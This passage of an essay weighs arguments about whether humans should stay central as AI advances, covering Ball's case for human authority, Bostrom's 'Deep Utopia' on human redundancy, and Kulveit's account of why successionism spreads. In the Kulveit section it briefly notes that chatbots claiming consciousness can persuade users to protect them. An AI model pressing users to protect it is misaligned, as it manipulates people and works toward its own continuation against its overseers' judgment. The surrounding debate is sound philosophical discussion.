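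The rest of the case for keeping humans central depends on the argument from history, that humans built civilization, and this argument has problems. Founders often lose control of the companies they built, and most people think this is fair if they sold their shares. People alive today inherited writing and law rather than inventing them, and claims to rule based on inherited merit have often failed. The samurai's long rule did not persuade Japan's reformers that the class was entitled to keep governing. If history is all that humans have to offer, they might end up with a largely ceremonial role, like Queen Victoria's, while machines run the government.

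Ball calls the past an inheritance and living people its stewards, so he could reply that civilisation is more like a family house than a public office. A family may decide what happens to its house even if a lodger would manage it better, and the lodger does not become an owner by reading every book in the library. Ball accepts that machines, which have learned from nearly everything people have written, are heirs "in some sense", but he does not think this gives them an equal claim. This is his best case for authority, but it depends on treating civilisation as property, and people made property law to settle disputes among themselves.

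Ball briefly mentions another reason, which is that human lives can go better or worse and people have to live with the consequences of their decisions. This supports human authority better than history does, since those who will suffer from a mistake have a strong claim to be able to correct it. They need not make every decision themselves. A passenger who chooses the destination and can stop the car loses very little by letting someone else drive, but Ball's passengers can do neither. The argument's drawback is that it would apply equally to any machine that could suffer, and it also gives animals a claim that they cannot make for themselves.

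Keeping humanity in authority might also mean giving authority to very few people. A hostile review in The Harvard Salient says that Ball's way of resisting the consensus would limit knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, though it may put his proposals in the worst light. But if civilisation belongs to everybody whose ancestors built it, a small group of officials and executives has no special right to steer it. Ball hopes that AI will let people ask bolder questions and become what he calls "a man expanded".

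### Purpose without usefulness

People who are no longer the central actors might also be bored. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, famous for warning about dangerous AI, asks what people would do if AI went well and nobody needed human effort for anything. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, most earlier utopias were what Bostrom calls "shallow", meaning that people still had problems but handled them better. Bostrom imagines a world that has solved those problems.

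Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. He thinks a society could deal with this by changing its culture. Schools could teach children to enjoy conversation, nature and the arts instead of preparing them for jobs.

In deep redundancy, these other activities lose their practical point too. Daniel S. Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, gives the example of Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to go to the gym if he wants to be fit. If a pill worked better than exercise, he would not have to do that either. In Bostrom's more extreme cases, a machine might choose a better present for a wife than her husband could, or comfort a crying child better than a parent. Even the mathematician who has to think through a proof herself to understand it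 might no longer need to, if technology could put the understanding directly into her brain.

Bostrom thinks life need not be empty. People could enjoy themselves enormously, and pleasure needs no further purpose. They could also set themselves goals that require their own effort. Carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in would not be golf, and someone whose goal is to climb a mountain unaided cannot have a machine do it for them. Other goals come from relationships and traditions. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute, and people may feel that only the living can properly honour their dead.

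Such goals can seem hollow when people choose them only to have something to do. Marathon runners work very hard at something no one needs, which suggests that such goals don't have to feel hollow. But most runners also have jobs or families that depend on them, and running is good for their health. Lee Sedol stopped enjoying Go after AlphaGo beat him, even though the rules and his opponents hadn't changed. Neither example shows what people would feel if nothing they did were useful.

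Deep redundancy could also extend to government, which connects Bostrom's question with Ball's. Suppose an AI system reliably chose better laws than any parliament, by the voters' own standards. People would no longer need elections to get good laws, but they might still want to hold them, as a climber might still want to climb a mountain that has a cable car. The climber mostly risks her own safety, though, while voters who insist on choosing for themselves could impose worse laws on people who would have preferred the AI's, and on children who had no say.

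### Comforting stories on both sides

In his essay, Kulveit asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Like those errors, conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that relieves this discomfort can spread even if it is false or harmful.

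He thinks people who build AI have a lot of this discomfort. They want to see themselves as heroes, as almost everyone does, yet they work to make AI more capable while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that might end it. Successionism removes all of this discomfort because it lets them see themselves as parents of a higher form of life and regard the loss as progress. It can draw on ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty or the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may help it spread, since those that claim to be conscious can persuade users to protect them.

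Kulveit says openly that he believes successionism is false and dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one reader objected that a similar story could explain almost any belief, including Kulveit's own worry about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that part of the appeal of believing in AI doom is the feeling of knowing an important secret. Another reader of the post complained that people mostly use this kind of analysis to find a scientific-sounding reason why their opponents are wrong.

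Kulveit answered that many ideas, such as stopping at red lights, spread because they are useful. He said he chose successionism because it spreads without helping anyone predict or build anything, and because he knows of almost no philosophers who endorse it. He conceded that he could have used several examples, and said he has some similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom.

Kulveit's explanation fits stories in which humans always stay central just as well. These stories ease the same grief about obsolescence and let people build AI without feeling like villains. Altman comes close to saying this in his "main characters" remark, since he did not make people's good feelings depend on whether the story would be true. Ball's version is more demanding because he admits that people could lose, but it still lets an OpenAI executive help build the technology and stand with those who resist its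 rule. Kulveit himself calls for "viable pro-human ideologies", and an ideology in which humans have barely begun to reach their potential is comforting too.

A comforting belief can still be true. A patient may be relieved to hear that a lump is harmless, and the lump may in fact be harmless. If comfort explains why people hold a belief, that is a reason to look again at the arguments, and both successionists and their opponents have arguments that do not depend on how anyone feels.

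Kulveit's theory makes one testable prediction. He says the discomfort is strongest among people close to AI development and grows as AGI approaches. If so, both kinds of comforting story should be more common among AI company staff than among outsiders who expect the same progress, and both should become more common as the technology improves. A survey that found this would still leave some doubt about the theory, because the staff may have seen something the outsiders have not.
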